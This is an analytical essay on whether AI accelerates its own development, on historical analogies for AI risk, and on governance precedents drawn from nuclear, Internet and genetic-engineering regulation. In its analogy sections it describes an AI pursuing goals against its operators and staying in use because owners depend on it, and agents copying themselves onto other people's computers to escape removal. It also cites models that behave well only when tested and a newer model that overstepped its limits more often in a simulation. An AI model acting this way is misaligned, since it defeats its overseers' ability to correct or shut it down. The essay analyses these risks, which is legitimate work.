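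Even excellent AI researchers might not produce runaway progress, because experiments take time. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a model, and each new model cuts the time needed for the next by a fifth. The models take 12 months, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and so on. The total never exceeds 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so in theory the company could build any number of models within five years. But if every model needs at least six months of computing, each one from the fifth on takes six months, and the company builds only two a year. OpenAI calls computing power a limiting factor that may become more important as other limits ease.

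These figures are good evidence that the companies delegate much more work to AI than they did a year ago, but weaker evidence about the pace of progress. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic is more direct evidence of that pace, though outsiders cannot check it. The feedback loop would be easier to confirm if models improved faster at a company whose staff and computing power had stayed the same. If progress only keeps up with spending on chips and researchers, AI still contributes little to its own development.

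### Were past fears mostly wrong?

Some writers find history reassuring. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* calls the panic over AI the latest in a series, and says the earlier ones all proved wrong. Its examples include a magazine's 1964 claim that the world had entered an age of famine, and warnings in the early 1970s that the Earth could not sustain four billion people. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes a recurring pattern in which inventions provoke wonder, then fear, then laws that entrench established companies and suppress experiments. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* draws the milder conclusion that most inventions brought both good and bad results, and advises people to focus on a technology's effects rather than broad fears about it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Lessons of History*, the law professor Matthew Tokson examines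 whether past fears about technology support conclusions about AI.

The first of the four checks is whether an argument includes a mechanism. The only mechanism in the reassuring argument is usually that people adapt, which explains some cases well. Population growth did not lead to famine, partly because plant breeders developed wheat and rice with much higher yields. But they did so partly because they took the danger seriously, so the example is a poor reason to ignore warnings. Adaptation also requires time and a chance to recover from mistakes. People have both when they use AI in office work, where a firm can drop a bad tool, but not when AI is used in a cyber attack or a war.

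Some of the past alarms in the table were correct. Hand weavers correctly expected the power loom to ruin their trade, and critics of portfolio insurance rightly warned that everyone might sell at once. In this small sample, fears about a whole society have a worse record than fears about a particular group. Claims that AI will end all employment therefore deserve more scepticism than translators' claims that it will lower their pay.

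In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and many similar predictions of mental decline have failed since. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* draws a more careful conclusion from this record, which is that past failures should lower the initial probability we give to a new alarm but cannot show that it is false. This is right, but what to do also depends on how serious the harm would be. Suppose only one alarm in 20 turns out to be justified. We could reasonably ignore a 5% chance that a new office program will waste some money, but almost nobody would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing.

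If the reassuring view is right and AI is an ordinary case, reported harms should become rarer or milder within a few years of each new use, as companies and governments adjust. If serious incidents keep increasing while companies are trying hard to prevent them, the record of past panics is a poor guide to AI.

### Conquests, invasive species and golden retrievers

Other people find history alarming. The economist James Miller lists thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong and gives precedents for each. He compares the danger of a more capable system taking power to Hernán Cortés's defeat of the Aztecs, Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire and the British colonisation of Australia. He also cites invasive species, such as the brown tree snake in Guam, to show how a few newcomers can overrun an ecosystem.

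The conquests depended less on intelligence than the comparison suggests. Cortés had thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule, Pizarro arrived during a civil war, and European diseases weakened both empires. Miller mentions most of this himself. The cases therefore show that a small, well-organised force can take over a divided society by capturing a few key positions. To do the same, an AI system would need a goal that conflicted with its operators' wishes and the ability to keep running without their permission. Unlike the Spaniards, it would start out on computers that belong to the other side. This difference is important, but it matters less if the system's owners depend on it too heavily to switch it off.

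Miller's example of OpenAI illustrates this dependence better than the conquests do. The board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after more than 90% of the staff threatened to resign. A hospital that could no longer function without an AI system would also have the right to turn it off but little practical freedom to do so. If this dependence is the important mechanism, AI systems that misbehave will stay in use longest in organisations that have no other way of doing the work. Researchers could check this by comparing similar incidents.

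The tree snake spread because it reproduced without human help and had few enemies on Guam. AI would meet these conditions if agents could copy themselves to other people's computers and obtain enough processing power to keep running. Large models need expensive chips whose owners would probably notice, which would slow the spread. If AI does spread this way, investigators should find agents still running on machines outside their developer's control after the developer has tried to remove them. Miller's list also has a selection problem, because it contains successful invasions and omits the many introduced species that died out.

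The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected in 2024 to most analogies of this kind. He thinks people often choose them for the impression they make and then treat them as arguments. His best example is Ajeya Cotra's comparison of training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee that might later attack its owner. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. A comparison to any of these animals can illustrate a possible outcome without being evidence of how likely it is.

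Barnett's retriever comparison is only meant to expose an arbitrary choice, but it can be tested like the others. Retrievers are gentle because breeders selected friendly dogs over many generations. AI developers also select for helpful behaviour, so the comparison partly holds. However, some AI models can recognise a test and could behave well only during it, whereas a dog's good behaviour does not depend on the breeder watching. If selection worked as well in AI as in dogs, newer models should overstep their limits less often than older ones. In the British simulation, the newer of two OpenAI models did so far more often, although it was also better at carrying out attacks.

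Barnett recommends detailed arguments about AI itself. He expected AI systems to share many human concepts because they learn from human writing, and expected developers to inspect and correct them as they spread through society. This argument is more specific than a comparison with an animal, but it still extends the trends of 2024 into the future, and people judge how far a trend will continue partly from past cases. His objection applies most strongly to analogies whose underlying causes nobody has analyzed.

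### Which kind of governance suits AI in 2026?

Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and argues that each type of AI needs the kind of governance that worked for technologies with similar risks, costs and physical components. The Internet is his example of a technology that seemed to pose no danger to life when it began. Engineers' organisations set its technical standards by consensus, and governments played a mostly minor role.

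| Kind of AI | Suggested model | Do the conditions hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious risks, costly to build and use, depends on physical assets that governments can monitor | Nuclear technology: an international agency | The physical ones do for the largest models, but there is little agreement on the risks |
| Minimal risks | The Internet: private bodies agree on standards | Yes for many everyday tools, no for the most capable agents |
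| Serious risks, but cheap to build | Genetic engineering: trusted scientific bodies help to agree on rules | Partly, for smaller published models that people can adapt |

Vermeer doesn't recommend the encryption model for any of them. Export controls set national security against the interests of American companies, and he warns governments not to rely heavily on controlling software or model weights.

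All three kinds of AI exist at once, so the choice of precedent depends on the system. A translation program needs no inspectors, but the largest training runs resemble the nuclear case in their cost and in the size of the buildings they occupy. Following the nuclear precedent also requires rivals to agree that the danger is serious, and in 2026 even Americans disagree about this. OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). A few days later, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

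Agreement may still come. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause their largest experiments, but Vermeer notes that even many of its signatories ignored it. He predicted that a pause would probably fail without a consensus on the risks, but that an incident that alerted the public to catastrophic danger might change this. The attack on Hugging Face led to pauses inside companies but no binding limits. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson described two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that only money and physical constraints restrained them. The later agreement between Washington and Beijing to hold talks has not changed that.

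The physical conditions that would let governments control AI as they control nuclear weapons may not last. Vermeer warns that hardware controls will fail if people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers, and better training methods are making that more feasible. Governments therefore have a reason to start recording where the largest groups of chips are before they agree on how the chips may be used, because controlling the chips may no longer be useful by the time they agree.
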